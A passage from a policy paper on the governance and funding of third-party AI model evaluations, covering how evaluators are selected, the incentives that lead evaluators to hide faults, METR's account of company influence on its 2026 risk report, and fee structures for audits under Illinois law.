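Much therefore depends on who controls the operator. If the Frontier Model Forum assigned evaluators under its present board of company representatives, developers would still choose their testers, though as a group. This is an improvement when members worry about each other's accidents, because each wants a gentle test of its own model and strict tests of the others, and a common rule has to treat them alike. But if they all want the same thing, such as reassuring results before a vote on a new law, choosing as a group doesn't help.

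The operator could reduce the risk further by drawing evaluators at random from a qualified list, giving them contracts for several years, and keeping the members' staff out of renewal decisions. It could also have a second evaluator repeat some tests. Suppose the operator repeats one test in ten, a second test always reveals a hidden fault, and an evaluator caught hiding one loses its place, which is worth 36. An evaluator that hides a fault then loses 3.6 on average. That is less than a loss of 5.4 from honesty, but more than the 1.8 an honest evaluator would lose on average if it had only a 5% chance of losing its place. Random assignment and repeated tests work better together than either does alone, and the repeats add about 10% to testing costs.

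Companies can influence an assessment in ways other than paying for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

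METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the assessment. Before approving its confidential information for publication, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also have information about themselves removed, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to these removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR stands by its findings but thinks future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

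Neither donations nor pooled payment would stop a company from restricting an evaluator's access to its models. A consortium could use its membership contract to require every member to give the assigned evaluator a stated level of access, and to require the operator to announce any withdrawal. A developer that broke the contract would lose access to the shared tests. How serious a threat this would be depends on how much the developer needed the tests.

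It is unclear whether Illinois would count an auditor that a consortium selected and paid as one that the developer had hired. If so, members could meet the legal requirement through the operator and share the cost of training auditors. If not, they could still agree on a common list of auditors and a minimum contract length.

### Charges for use, flat fees and outside money

| Arrangement | Who pays | Does the payment rise with use? |
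|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Formula not public |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropists | No |
| MLCommons | Members, by number of employees | No |
| METR's risk assessments | Donors, with free model use from developers | Not for researchers' time |
| Apollo Research | The party that commissions the work | Yes |
| Illinois audits | Each large developer | One audit a year is compulsory |
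| Illinois agency's costs | Large developers, pro rata | Basis of the shares may vary |
| California's recognised auditors | Whoever chooses to hire one | Yes |

None of these arrangements has a Pigouvian charge or returns money to members that use less of a scarce resource. The fees that rise with use pay the evaluator or auditor for its work. They reflect the delays one developer causes others only if the evaluator raises its price when it is busy.

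When testing is free, as METR's is, something other than price has to limit it. In the running example, developers that could have any number of free tests would ask for 13, 14 and 15. Those 42 tests would cost 1,764 but be worth only 295 to the developers. METR avoids this by choosing its own projects, much as INPO decides when to visit a plant. The number of tests then depends on what METR and its donors consider important. This may be better for the public than what developers would buy, but it may not match the developers' launch dates.

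The Illinois law could soon make a charge for busy periods useful. Every large developer that already qualifies will need an auditor from the same date, and few people have the necessary skills. Suppose six developers need one audit each, and the cost of the audits in any two-month period is the square of their number. Holding all six in one period would cost 36, while spreading them over six periods would cost 6. A developer that joined five others would add 11 to the cost, compared with 1 in an empty period. If the law lets developers choose when in the year to hold their audits, an operator could charge for this difference and return the revenue in equal shares.

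Outside donors support work whose results many people can use, such as new test methods and public assessments of the whole industry. They also give evaluators income that developers do not control. Members' dues could fund the shared work at a modest cost to each company, but they could not replace the independent income, because METR would have to turn down developers' money even if it came through a common pool. A consortium without an outside subsidy would need evaluators willing to accept payment from developers, as Apollo Research is, and would have to protect their independence through its own rules.
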